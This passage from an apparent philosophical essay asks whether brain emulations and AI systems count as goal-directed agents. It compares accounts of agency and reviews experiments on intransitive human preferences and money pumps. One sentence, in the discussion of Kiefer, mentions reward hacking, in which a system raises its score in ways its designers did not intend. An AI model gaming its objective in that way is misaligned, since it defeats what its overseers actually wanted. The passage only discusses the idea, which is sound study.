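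Rajcic and Søgaard also do not expect researchers to find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that goals are not directly encoded in the weights, although they grant that their choice of classifier might explain the result. Their inference seems too strong, because the weights determine what each network does, and running a network on examples from both tasks should reveal which one it had learned. The experiment is better evidence that the information is hard to extract from the weights than that it is missing.

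The best reply to the main claim accepts that agency is relative to an observer but denies that this makes it arbitrary. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* attributes this position to Dennett. How well the intentional stance predicts something for a given observer is an objective fact, even though no observer-independent fact settles whether that thing is an agent. Similarly, a passenger's speed depends on whether one measures it from the train or the platform, but people who agree on the reference point get the same answer. Once researchers have fixed the environment, the target variables and the candidate goals, anyone who calculates the mouse's score will get 0.19. Rajcic and Søgaard come close to conceding this, since they are willing to treat the measures as useful tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where they fit.

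That is enough for comparing a person with her emulation. If the two have the same policy, they must get the same score in the same surroundings, whichever framework the observer uses. In practice their surroundings would differ. An emulation might spend its days in a virtual office, and its score could rise or fall as the robot's does from one building to another. A gap between their scores would therefore show that the copying had changed her only if someone had tested both in the same situations.

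## Judging agency from internal structure

Two systems can have the same policy but produce it in entirely different ways. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block used an extreme case of this to argue that intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence, and his argument applies equally to agency.

### Block's lookup table

Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, and keep the ones in which one side always replies sensibly. A machine stores these conversations. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. The machine answers sensibly without working anything out, and Block concludes that the intelligence in the conversation belongs to the programmers.

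A table can store actions as easily as sentences. Suppose a table listed every sequence of sights and sounds that the woman with the job interview could experience, along with what she would do after each one. A robot following the table would take the taxi when she would and ring a friend when she would. Any measure based only on behaviour would give them the same score, even though the robot never compares the taxi with the bus.

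Nobody could build this table. Even if the woman had only ten possible experiences each second, there would be 10^100 possible sequences after 100 seconds, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. This is a good practical reason to set the case aside, since any real machine that behaves flexibly for hours must be computing its actions. But an observer who reasons this way cares about what happens inside the machine and is using behaviour as evidence of it.

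Unlike the table, an emulation by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition reproduces the brain's internal causes as well as its outputs. If agency depends on the pattern of causes inside a system, a faithful emulation is an agent exactly when the original person is. The two could differ in agency only if agency also depends on what a system is made of, how it stays in existence or how much control others have over it.

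### Wei Dai's robot

In the comments on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Wei Dai describes a robot that raises a similar problem on a much smaller scale. It plans its shots but behaves just like Alexander's robot. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, and its utility function counts blue cells as bad.

Suppose each blue cell is worth −1 and the grid contains three. The robot expects −3 if it moves on and −2 if it fires, so it fires. In the hologram room this prediction is wrong, but the robot never revises it and fires again on the next visit. An engineer could make the robot leave blue things alone by changing −1 to +1. Alexander's robot has only a rule about when to fire, so it has no such number to change.

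Wei Dai asks what his robot "actually wants", given that the world isn't a grid of coloured cells. A natural answer is that it has a goal about a world that doesn't exist. People sometimes have such goals too. Someone who leaves out food to please a ghost chooses an action for its expected effect, and is an agent in the broad sense even if there are no ghosts. Some replies suggest that tampering with the robot's camera might satisfy its goal just as well, but that doesn't follow from the design Wei Dai describes, since the grid contains no camera and the robot predicts only one kind of effect.

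### Lists of abilities

The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested in 2020 that goal-directed agency consists of six abilities:

- **Self-awareness:** the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- **Planning:** it considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones.
- **Consequentialism:** it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
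- **Scale:** its choices are sensitive to effects that are far away or far in the future.
- **Coherence:** the whole system works towards the plan it judges best.
- **Flexibility:** it adapts its plans as circumstances change.

Each ability comes in degrees, and Ngo would call a system goal-directed if it does well on most of them. Coherence in his sense requires a goal to last for more than a few minutes, but not forever. The woman could want the job for a month, lose interest and still count as coherent, although she would not be an agent in the strict sense.

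People do fairly well on this list, though not perfectly. They act from habit, copy each other and often consider only plans they have seen someone else carry out. Their goals also tend to have unspoken limits. Ngo points out that a person who wants a coffee could order ten to be surer that one arrives, but people don't usually think of the goal as maximizing their chance of getting coffee. Wei Dai's robot has a simple form of consequentialism, since it compares predicted outcomes, but it looks only one step ahead and doesn't represent its own existence. Block's table doesn't compare predicted outcomes at all.

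Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper they updated in 2026, avoid drawing a line between agents and everything else. They describe seven capacities, each of which can be more or less developed:

1. **Representation** of the surroundings, the system's own state and the things it could do.
2. **Goal-directedness**, which means having goals or values and directing resources towards them.
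3. **Expectation**, or assigning expected values to the available behaviours.
4. **Decision-making**, or selecting and starting a behaviour, for instance because of its expected value.
5. **Planning and self-monitoring** over sequences of actions.
6. **Learning** from the difference between what the system expected and what happened.
7. **Autonomy**, or exercising the other six without outside control.

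A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of this, since it only produces a fixed response to a stimulus. A sponge larva can swim towards light, avoid threats and find somewhere on a reef to settle, but it cannot plan. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and checks the dust level is somewhat similar. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva and the vacuum cleaner are agents, as long as we remember how limited they are. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, is far more capable, but only within its games.

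A flawed emulation would fare differently on the two lists. If its builders kept the synapses fixed, it could hardly learn, which would count against it directly on Chai and Railton's list. Ngo's list has no separate entry for learning, so the same fault would show up only through poorer planning and flexibility. Even a perfect copy of the woman's mind might have a lower profile than hers, because its situation could give it less autonomy. A company that could pause the emulation, restart it or choose everything it saw would have a kind of control over it that employers don't have over people.

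Neither list explains how to find these abilities in an unfamiliar system. Someone who knows that a planner considers many plans would still need a way to recognise a planner in a brain or a large program.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experiment to identify agents, which it defines as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

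Their main example is a mouse on a strip of three squares, starting in the middle. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The ground is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slides the other way otherwise. Its chances of getting the cheese are:

- Aim right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- Aim left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

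A mouse that wants cheese should aim right. Suppose the experimenters then make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the way it intends only a quarter of the time. It should now aim left, because that will make it slide right three quarters of the time. If the mouse learns about the change and adapts, that is evidence that it was choosing its direction for the sake of the outcome.

The experimenters can also find out what the mouse is after. They give it the same chance of cheese wherever it ends up, then alter the ice again. If the mouse no longer responds, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. To check that it values the cheese for its own sake, they remove any further effects of getting the cheese and see whether the mouse still responds to where the cheese is. Finally, they make its choice of direction have no effect. A mouse that chooses its direction to get cheese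 should then stop responding to the cheese's location. Kenton and colleagues turn these steps into an algorithm that uses the results of such experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals of those decisions.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm gives the right answer under five assumptions. One is that every agent maximises expected utility after every intervention, which people do not reliably do. If the woman ignored news of a traffic jam because she was tired, the experiment could miss a decision she would have made on another day. The proof therefore doesn't cover people, but they can still fit the definition. Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents because people usually adapt when someone tells them that the consequences of their actions have changed. A faithful emulation would adapt in the same way, so it would also fit the definition.

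A thermostat would not adapt if its actions had a different effect. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. Similarly, they count the process that trains an AI system as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

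Wei Dai's robot chooses actions by their predicted consequences, which seems central to agency, but it always makes the same prediction. It would keep shooting even if laser fire started turning things blue. It therefore fails the causal test, as Alexander's robot does, unless the experimenter is allowed to edit its model of the world. A version that learned from its failures would pass, but it would also give up on the hologram, so it would no longer behave like Alexander's robot.

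Block's table is a harder case for the causal test. If someone told the woman that the taxi drivers were on strike, she would take the bus. The robot would do the same, because a complete table has an entry for that news. The causal test covers how a system would behave under changed conditions as well as how it has actually behaved, but not how it produces that behaviour. One could exclude the table by requiring that the adaptation come from the system itself and not from whoever wrote the entries, but that brings back the question of internal structure, which the test had seemed to avoid.

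### Why a general goal-achiever must contain a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any system able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model, an internal representation that predicts the results of different actions.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, in which the system can get from any state to any other. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action, and doesn't change over time. The system sees the whole state and has at least two actions. Its policy maps a goal and the history so far to an action, with no randomness. Goals can have several steps, such as "clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to the charger", and can include alternatives. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest alternative.

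The system doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, it must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible policy would, so a system with δ = 0.5 does at least half as well as possible. Let P be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state. An observer who knows only the policy can then calculate an estimate P̂ such that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

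If P is 0.6 and the system is perfect on goals up to depth 101, the estimate is off by at most 0.07. With a failure rate (δ) of 0.5, the limit rises to 0.10, but at depth 10,001 the same failure rate gives a limit of only 0.01. A system therefore needs accurate knowledge to pursue long sequences of goals with even moderate success.

The proof works by offering the system a series of choices. Suppose an observer wants to know how often the woman's bus is on time, and she won't tell him. He asks her to take the bus ten times and to commit herself, before the first trip, to one of two goals:

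- the bus is on time at most r times, or
- the bus is on time more than r times.

When r is 0, she picks "more than". As he raises r, she eventually switches to "at most". If the bus is on time with probability 0.6, the chance of at most five punctual trips is 0.37 and the chance of at most six is 0.62, so she switches when r reaches 6. The observer can infer that the true probability is between about 0.55 and 0.65. More trips would narrow this range, and similar questions about every other action would give him a complete model of her environment. If she sometimes picks the worse option, her switching point is less informative, which is why δ appears in the formula.

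Richens and colleagues also ran the procedure on simulated agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Systems that only look one step ahead are an exception. If every goal concerns what happens immediately after the first action, even a perfect policy gives no reliable information about the probabilities, because it only has to pick the best action, not reflect how much better that action is than the others. A simple reactive machine like Alexander's robot can therefore do its job without a world model.

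People don't fit the original assumptions very well, since they see little of their surroundings and often act unpredictably. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. The version for policies with some randomness requires δ to be below one half and gives a less precise estimate. Cifuentes also shows that the system needs to handle only goals made of two alternative sequences of steps, a much smaller set than all goals of a given depth. The real world is still not a small environment with unchanging probabilities, so the theorem can hardly be said to prove anything about a particular person. But the theorem does make it hard to see how someone could get around a city, hold down a job and cook dinner without knowing a good deal about how the world works.

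None of this implies that the system has one overriding goal. In the theorem, somebody else supplies the goals, and the system only has to be good at achieving whichever one it receives. A taxi driver who can reach any address must know the streets, but we can't infer from this where she goes on her day off. Richens and colleagues also don't assume that the system obeys the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. A person could use a good world model to advance her career on Monday and to undermine it on Friday.

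The theorem also doesn't establish that the system uses its model to plan. "Contain" here means that an observer could work out the environment's probabilities from the policy, and Richens and colleagues say they have not shown how a system uses the model. A lookup table with an entry for every goal and history would contain a world model in this sense, because an observer could derive one from the entries. The theorem is therefore evidence that a capable emulation would have the knowledge that agency in the broad sense requires, but it doesn't provide a way to distinguish a system that plans from Block's machine.

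The procedure suits people better if the observer assumes only that the woman chooses well given her own beliefs. It then recovers those beliefs instead of the facts. If she wrongly thought the bus was on time 80% of the time, for example, she would switch at a higher r. Researchers could in principle offer the same choices to her and to her emulation. If the two chose differently, that would suggest the copying had altered her beliefs.

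### Biological accounts of agency

The accounts so far begin with a system that already has goals or receives them from someone else. Biologists and some philosophers think these accounts leave out the most important question of why anything has goals at all.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, contrast living things with machines such as thermostats. A thermostat and a cell both keep something within limits. But a user decides what temperature the thermostat should maintain, and the thermostat doesn't produce its own parts. A cell continually rebuilds the structures that keep it going, and it dies if it stops. There is therefore such a thing as going well or badly for the cell, whether or not anyone is watching. The authors distinguish four conditions that people often run together:

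- **Autonomy:** the system regenerates the structures it depends on, while exchanging matter with its surroundings.
- **Goal-directedness:** it maintains the conditions that keep it viable.
- **Agency:** it anticipates possible futures and adjusts its dealings with its surroundings accordingly, and this anticipation comes from its own organisation.
- **Open-endedness:** it can change what counts as viable for it, and its means of sensing and acting.

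Judging agency from internal structure avoids a problem with definitions based on stability alone. Flames and hurricanes also keep themselves going for a while, so an observer who looked only for a preferred state might have to call them agents. Internal structure also explains why a hungry woman looks for food, whereas a utility function only records that she does.

A faithful emulation would inherit her hunger and look for virtual food, but she wouldn't need it, because technicians would keep her hardware running whether or not she ate. She would still anticipate the future, which is part of what López-Díaz and Gershenson mean by agency, but she would lack the self-maintenance on which they think biological agency rests. They don't claim that this settles the matter for machines. They treat having purposes of one's own as one sign among several, which isn't enough to separate every organism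 from every possible machine.

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, takes a harder line. He argues that sophisticated agency requires "mortal" computation, a term from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton for computing in which the software can't outlive its hardware. Brains are mortal in this sense. Ordinary digital programs are not, since anyone can copy them to another machine. Kiefer is writing about AI and simulated agents in general, but his argument would apply to a digital brain emulation:

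1. Desires are states that produce action from within a system. Almost any physical trace can store information about the world, but a desire has to help set the system in motion.
2. In living things, this motion comes from the spontaneous fluctuations of their physical parts, which the organism's structure channels into action. The physical process and the mental process are the same process.
3. A digital computer suppresses such fluctuations. It has to treat each transistor as on or off despite heat and noise, or the program fails.
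4. A digitally simulated agent therefore isn't driven by its own physical activity and has no real desires.

He compares a digital program to a sign made of burning letters. The fire is real, but the message depends only on the shape of the letters, so any other light source would work. But in a living thing, the fire itself would be doing the thinking.

People want emulations partly because a file can be backed up and moved. If Kiefer is right, that same portability rules out agency, because a mind that can be detached from its hardware has no motivation of its own.

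### The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causes, its interactions with other states and the behaviour it leads to. On this view, a state that makes the woman look for food when her energy is low, and stops when she has eaten, is hunger whatever it is made of. If they are right, Kiefer's second premise describes how brains produce desires but doesn't establish that nothing else could.

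The fluctuations he considers essential affect behaviour by changing when neurons fire. A faithful emulation would include random variation with the same statistics, so its simulated neurons would fire at times when the real ones might have fired. If the other details its builders leave out affect neither behaviour nor how the parts interact, it is hard to see why wanting something should depend on those details.

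Kiefer answers that replacing software randomness with random noise from real hardware would be a first step, but that in an organism the dependence on hardware runs through the whole system. He also argues that the physical uncertainty in a brain directly constitutes the uncertainty in its beliefs. A digital machine can only represent that uncertainty in a code, because engineers make its physical states as close to certain as they can. He therefore rejects functionalism for finely graded beliefs, such as being 60% rather than 65% confident that the bus will be on time.

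A functionalist can grant that the transistors are predictable and still deny that the woman's beliefs have changed. If she would accept the same bets as before, for the same internal reasons, little could make her confidence 65% rather than 60%. Much also depends on whether simulating a choice is like simulating a calculation, which gives a real answer, or like simulating a storm, which makes nobody wet. An emulation that chooses the taxi and sends a message to the taxi company has ordered a real taxi.

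Kiefer's complaint that a simulated agent is governed by a program it can't rewrite also seems weaker for emulations than for some other software, because people can't rewrite the physics of their own neurons either. His worry about "reward hacking", in which a system raises its score in ways its designers didn't intend, mainly concerns systems built to maximise a coded objective. He extends it to objectives spread throughout a program, but an emulation's program would contain equations for neurons, and any objectives would be the ones the person already had.

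The functionalist reply is stronger if the question is how an emulation would behave. Kiefer's definition of agency counts a fire as a minimal case but excludes a digital copy of a scheming politician. The copy would still scheme if we didn't call it an agent, and a similar point applies to Mandelbaum's doubts about desire. The biological accounts may matter more to whether an emulation's goals are truly its own, or whether anything is good or bad for it. Even on Kiefer's account, the obstacle is digital hardware, not emulation itself. An analogue device that used its own fluctuations the way a brain does might qualify as an agent, though it would be much harder to copy.

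### Five systems compared

In the table below, the chess engine searches ahead but no longer learns, and the emulation runs on a digital computer and can learn. Kenton and colleagues give the verdicts on thermostats and humans in their row, and López-Díaz and Gershenson describe the thermostat's purpose as external. Most other entries apply an account to a new case. Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't define agency, so their row shows whether a world model must be present.

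| Account | Thermostat | Blue-minimizing robot | Chess engine | Human | Faithful emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo | No | No | Partly: plans and weighs outcomes, but only within the game | Yes, with uneven coherence and scale | Same as the human |
| Chai and Railton | Very low profile | Very low profile | High on planning, low on learning and autonomy | High profile | Same, but perhaps less autonomy |
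| Kenton and colleagues | No, unless the design process counts | No, unless the design process counts | No, if it can't adapt to new rules | Yes | Yes |
| Richens and colleagues | Not required | Not required | Not required by the theorem, but built into the program | Probably, for a person who can achieve many goals | Same as the human |
| López-Díaz and Gershenson | No: a user assigns its purpose | No: its builders assign its purpose | No: its builders assign its purpose | Yes | Unclear: it anticipates but doesn't maintain itself |
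| Kiefer | No sophisticated agency | No sophisticated agency | No sophisticated agency | Yes | No, because the hardware is digital |

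## How far human choices fit the model of an agent

Under most accounts based on internal structure, people count as agents whether or not one utility function fits everything they choose. The second premise is that no fixed function fits all of a person's choices. Experimenters can't follow anyone through every context, so they usually pick one condition that a utility function has to meet and offer people choices in which they might violate it. Many have picked transitivity, the axiom that rules out circular preferences.

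### Tversky's circular choices

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to make people choose in circles. He used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize when they compared neighbouring gambles and the better odds when they compared gambles far apart. Someone who follows that rule prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but prefers e to a.

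Tversky tried the gambles on 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed this tendency. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to stop them remembering earlier answers. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Going by majority choices, six of the eight had circular preferences, and Tversky's statistical test ruled out chance for five of them.

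The students hadn't noticed that their choices were intransitive, and were almost certain that their preferences were transitive. In a second experiment, students chose between imaginary college applicants. A few of them emphatically denied that their choices could have been intransitive and asked to see the record.

Tversky wanted to know whether he could reliably produce circular preferences, and did not claim that people's preferences are generally circular. His results depended on which gambles he offered. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 met his screening criterion with the gambles above, but only 6 did when he doubled the gaps between the probabilities.

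### Circular preferences or changes of mind

A person can produce circular majorities without ever having circular preferences. In the 2011 article *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober imagine an academic who meets her student three times a week and always picks the nearest of three places, A, B and C. She teaches in a different building each day, so her ranking is ABC on Monday, BCA on Wednesday and CAB on Friday. Over the term she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

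Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested a different hypothesis, that a person has a transitive ranking at every moment but may have a different one at the next. Write P(x, y) for how often she picks x over y. Whenever she ranks x above y and y above z, she also ranks x above z, which implies

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1

The academic's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, just within the limit. Tversky's student chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and a over e 15%, which gives 1.15. This is over the limit, but 20 choices per pair is a small sample. Regenwetter and colleagues tested all of this student's choices together and found that someone who obeyed the limits would appear to break them by at least this much, by chance, about a third of the time. Only one of Tversky's eight students broke the limits by more than chance could easily explain.

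They also repeated the experiment on 18 unscreened students at the University of Illinois, adjusting the prizes for inflation and adding two more sets of gambles, one for cash and one for goods such as coffees and film rentals. One student broke the limits significantly in both sets of cash gambles, and nobody did in the set for goods. The article also reanalyses 107 older data sets that pooled many people's choices. Four showed significant violations, and a test with a 5% false positive rate would produce about five by chance.

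This is a strong reply to the popular claim that Tversky proved human preferences to be circular, but a much weaker objection to the second premise. The hypothesis allows a person's ranking to change between any two choices, so someone who tossed a coin every time would pass easily, with 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. A strict agent has to keep the same ranking. The academic keeps one, since "as short a walk as possible" covers all her choices, but it is hard to think of a similar rule for a student who prefers the $5.00 gamble on one trial and the $4.75 gamble on the next.

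Indifference might explain some of the wavering, but not all of it. An agent that values two gambles equally can pick either, but Tversky's student wavered on every pair, so all five gambles would need exactly the same utility. The student would then have had no reason to choose so unevenly between a and e.

Some circles also seem to be real. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around a mathematical oddity. Suppose three lotteries each have three equally likely prizes:

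- A pays 2, 4 or 9.
- B pays 1, 6 or 8.
- C pays 3, 5 or 7.

If someone plays two of these lotteries at once, A pays more than B, B more than C, and C more than A, each with probability 5/9. Anyone who always picks the lottery that is likelier to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Using pairs of lotteries inspired by these, Butler and Pogrebna found that such circular choices could be the most common pattern, even after they considered explanations in which people's preferences are transitive but variable. Circular preferences therefore occur, at least when someone designs the options to bring them out.

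### A measure of consistency

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, used an online experiment to measure how far people are from maximising something, which a count of circles does not show. They recruited 1,182 adults from a Dutch survey panel designed to represent the country's Dutch-speaking households, and gave each person 25 decisions. In each round, participants divided points between a blue account and a red account, knowing that only one would count and that each had an equal chance. Points were cheaper in one account than in the other, and the exchange rate changed from round to round. At the end the computer picked one round and paid €0.25 for each point in the account it had drawn.

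Their main measure is the critical cost efficiency index, which the economist Sydney Afriat proposed in 1972. Here is a small example:

1. In one round, a man can have up to 100 blue points, up to 50 red points, or a mixture. He takes 20 blue and 40 red, which uses 20/100 + 40/50 = 100% of his budget.
2. In another round, he can have up to 50 blue or up to 100 red. He takes 40 blue and 20 red, which again uses all of his budget.
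3. In the first round, 40 blue and 20 red would have cost only 40/100 + 20/50 = 80% of his budget. He could have had it with points to spare, so he seems to prefer what he took.
4. In the second round, 20 blue and 40 red would have cost only 80% of his budget, so he seems to prefer the opposite.

No utility function that favours more points over fewer fits both choices. If each budget were 20% smaller, he could not have chosen either rejected option and had any budget left over, so the contradiction would disappear. His index is therefore 0.8, compared with 1 for someone whose choices contain no contradictions.

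The average score was 0.881, which means the budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove a typical participant's contradictions. According to the online appendix by Choi and colleagues, 22.8% of participants had no contradictions and 45.2% scored above 0.95, a threshold that some economists treat as close enough to maximising. Simulated participants who chose at random averaged 0.659. In an earlier laboratory version with 50 decisions, students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954.

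The score seems to reflect something about people's lives outside the experiment as well as their skill with a mouse. Choi and colleagues compared households with similar incomes, education and family circumstances. Households had 15–19% more wealth when the person in charge of the finances scored one standard deviation higher. The link held under various statistical controls, although this correlation can't prove that consistency made anyone richer.

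A good score still falls well short of strict agency. A participant who puts every point into the blue account in every round scores a perfect 1, even though the red account would often have given him more points at the same odds. Swapping the two colours should make no difference to someone who cares only about money. When Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each decision to the data, with the colours swapped, the average score fell to 0.733. Even a perfect score on the original index shows only that some utility function over the two amounts fits the choices. That function need not weight outcomes by their probabilities, as expected utility requires.

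The experiment also can't detect inconsistency that appears only over longer periods. Choi and colleagues point out that an unobserved factor can affect what people want without creating contradictions if it stays fixed throughout the experiment. The woman who takes taxis when cheerful and buses when tired might score 1 on both a cheerful morning and a tired one, with a different utility function each time.

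In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum also found many inconsistencies in records of households' food spending. They calculated how much money a trader could extract from each one. Most of the amounts were small, and their test could not reject the hypothesis that the shoppers were rational.

### When inconsistency costs money

People also rank the same options differently depending on how someone asks. Suppose one bet pays $4 with a 90% chance and another pays $40 with a 10% chance. A man may say that he would rather play the first, yet put a price of $3.50 on it and $6 on the second. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. It makes him a target for a money pump:

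1. A trader sells him the long shot for $6.
2. She offers to swap it for the safer bet. He prefers the safer bet, so he agrees.
3. She buys the safer bet from him for $3.50.

He now has neither bet and is $2.50 poorer.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, concluded that preference reversal happens mainly because people overprice long shots, not because their preferences are circular. The size of the prize weighs more heavily when people name a price than when they choose. The man could therefore have one orderly ranking when choosing and another when pricing. That still violates strict agency, which requires the same function in every context, and it is harder to explain away than Tversky's circular preferences because the bets and the man's circumstances stay the same.

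Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, money-pumped participants by trading with them so that anyone whose prices contradicted their choices lost money. These contradictions became less common as the trading was repeated. So people can notice this kind of inconsistency and stop, at least when the loss is immediate and easy to trace.

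It is less clear whether they worked out what the bets were worth to them or only learned to avoid quoting prices that cost them money. The second lesson would not carry over to a new kind of choice. Outside the laboratory, most inconsistencies also go unpunished, because nobody is waiting to trade against a woman who takes the bus when she is tired.

### Alexander's buttons

The experiments test whether people's choices are consistent with each other. Scott Alexander instead asks whether there is a goal behind the choices at all. His blue-minimizing robot fires at blue things without wanting less blue. He distinguishes tendencies from preferences by imagining what a person would do with certain buttons.

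Alexander imagines being on a diet with a cookie in front of him. He feels an urge to eat it. If the cookie were gone and he had a red button that would teleport one from the shop into his stomach, he would feel no urge to press it. He would happily press a green button that removed the craving, although he would then eat fewer cookies. If someone took the cookie while he was distracted, he wouldn't be angry when he remembered it. Alexander calls the urge a tendency because it appears when the cookie is there and doesn't lead him to bring about a world in which he eats more cookies.

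A boy called Timmy wants to be an astronaut. He would press a button that made him one, but he would refuse to press a button that removed the ambition, because then he would never become an astronaut. If someone distracted him and he missed the deadline for astronaut school, he would be angry later. His ambition stays consistent across these situations, and Alexander counts it as something close to a genuine preference.

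Alexander thinks even conscious goals influence behaviour only weakly. Someone may believe that helping others matters more than anything and still give away much less than half of their income. He concludes that people are mostly behaviour-executors who model themselves as having goals. We can't predict our neighbours by tracing their neurons, so we consider what they want, and this works well enough that we do the same with ourselves. When we then fail to do what our supposed goals require, we are as confused as the robot would be in a room with a hologram.

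The buttons are a clever test because they change the situation but not the supposed goal. But they sort one person's wants into those that pass and those that fail, and Timmy's ambition passes. Alexander's "mostly" is therefore a claim about proportions, which he supports with examples but no count. The green button is also less reliable than the red one. A man of forty who has permanently failed the astronaut medical might be glad to lose the ambition because it now only makes him miserable, but it would be odd to infer that he had never really wanted to go to space.

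### Salamon's list

A goal can pass Alexander's test and still have little effect on what someone does. In 2010 Anna Salamon, who went on to co-found the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, listed things that people mostly fail to do about goals they sincerely hold. They seldom:

- ask themselves what they are trying to achieve;
- work out how they would know if they had achieved it, and track their progress;
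- get curious about anything that would help, and go and find it out;
- test many different methods, including ones they aren't used to;
- put most of their effort into the methods that work best;
- check that they really want the goal and that it is worth the effort;
- arrange their surroundings and company so that they keep going when they are frustrated or tempted.

Instead, she thinks, they act from habit or impulse, or pick something that merely feels connected with the goal. The woman with the job interview might spend the evening reading the company's website and never think of calling a friend who works there. Salamon thinks this happens because people are far better at reasoning in words than at being motivated by their conclusions. Someone can see that exercise would serve her goals without finding it any more appealing.

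Most readers will recognise themselves in Salamon's list, although it rests on observation and not on an experiment. But the people she describes do have goals, even if they pursue them badly. The items on her list count as failures only if the person was trying to do something.

### Long projects and second thoughts

Much human behaviour is hard to explain without goals. A student who decides at eighteen to become a surgeon may need fifteen years to get there. Along the way she memorises anatomy, borrows money, moves to another city and works through Christmas. If one hospital turns her down, she applies to another. These actions have little in common except that they help her become a surgeon, and no single cue could trigger them all.

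A sceptic could attribute much of her persistence to the medical school, and would be partly right. The school sets timetables, exams and deadlines, and she may only have to respond to each as it comes. This matters for an emulation, because copying her brain would not copy the school. Still, she chose the school, and she could leave it at any time in those fifteen years.

People also take steps to prevent their own lapses. A smoker gives his cigarettes to a friend, and a heavy sleeper puts the alarm clock across the room. Both expect a tendency to interfere with something they want, so they act in advance to prevent it. Alexander's dieter would be doing the same if he pressed the green button. So the cookie example involves a preference as well as a tendency, and he would press the button because of the preference.

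People can also ask what they would want if they thought about it properly. One of Tversky's students, shown his circular choices between applicants, said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." He treated the contradiction as something to correct, which Alexander's robot could never do. But when Tversky explained the rule that had produced the circle, the student called it a reasonable way to choose. He wanted to keep the rule but avoid its result. Reflection probably makes people more consistent, but there is little reason to assume that it would lead anyone to a single utility function, or to the same one regardless of the order in which they considered things.

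One reader turned Alexander's argument around, replying that if human beings fail some test for having goals, such as the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, the problem is with the test. The reader added that if goals are only a convenient fiction for predicting people, beliefs presumably are too, and then it is hard to say what anyone is doing when they try to find out the truth about robots.

This seems right about the ordinary word "goal". A definition that excludes the surgeon doesn't match what most people mean by an agent. The strict definition is still useful for the narrower purpose of specifying what must be true of a system for the mathematics of expected utility to apply to it. It causes trouble only when someone concludes that people don't really want anything because they don't maximise a fixed utility function.

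### By how much people fall short

How badly the model fails depends on how much of a person's life one function has to cover. The failure is moderate within a single online task. The average Dutch participant scored 0.881, about two thirds of the way from the random choosers' 0.659 to a perfect 1, and nearly a quarter of participants made no contradictory choices. The fit is worse when people are asked for prices as well as choices. It would presumably worsen further over a year of changing moods and company, though none of these experiments followed anyone for that long.

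"In every context" is a strict condition, since a single genuine reversal violates it. The second premise is therefore true of practically everyone, provided that outcomes exclude passing moods and the chooser's own actions. The same people easily qualify as agents in the broad sense. Even the student whose choices formed a cycle had looked at the prizes and the odds, and picked a gamble for what it might pay him.

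## How the human brain produces goal pursuit

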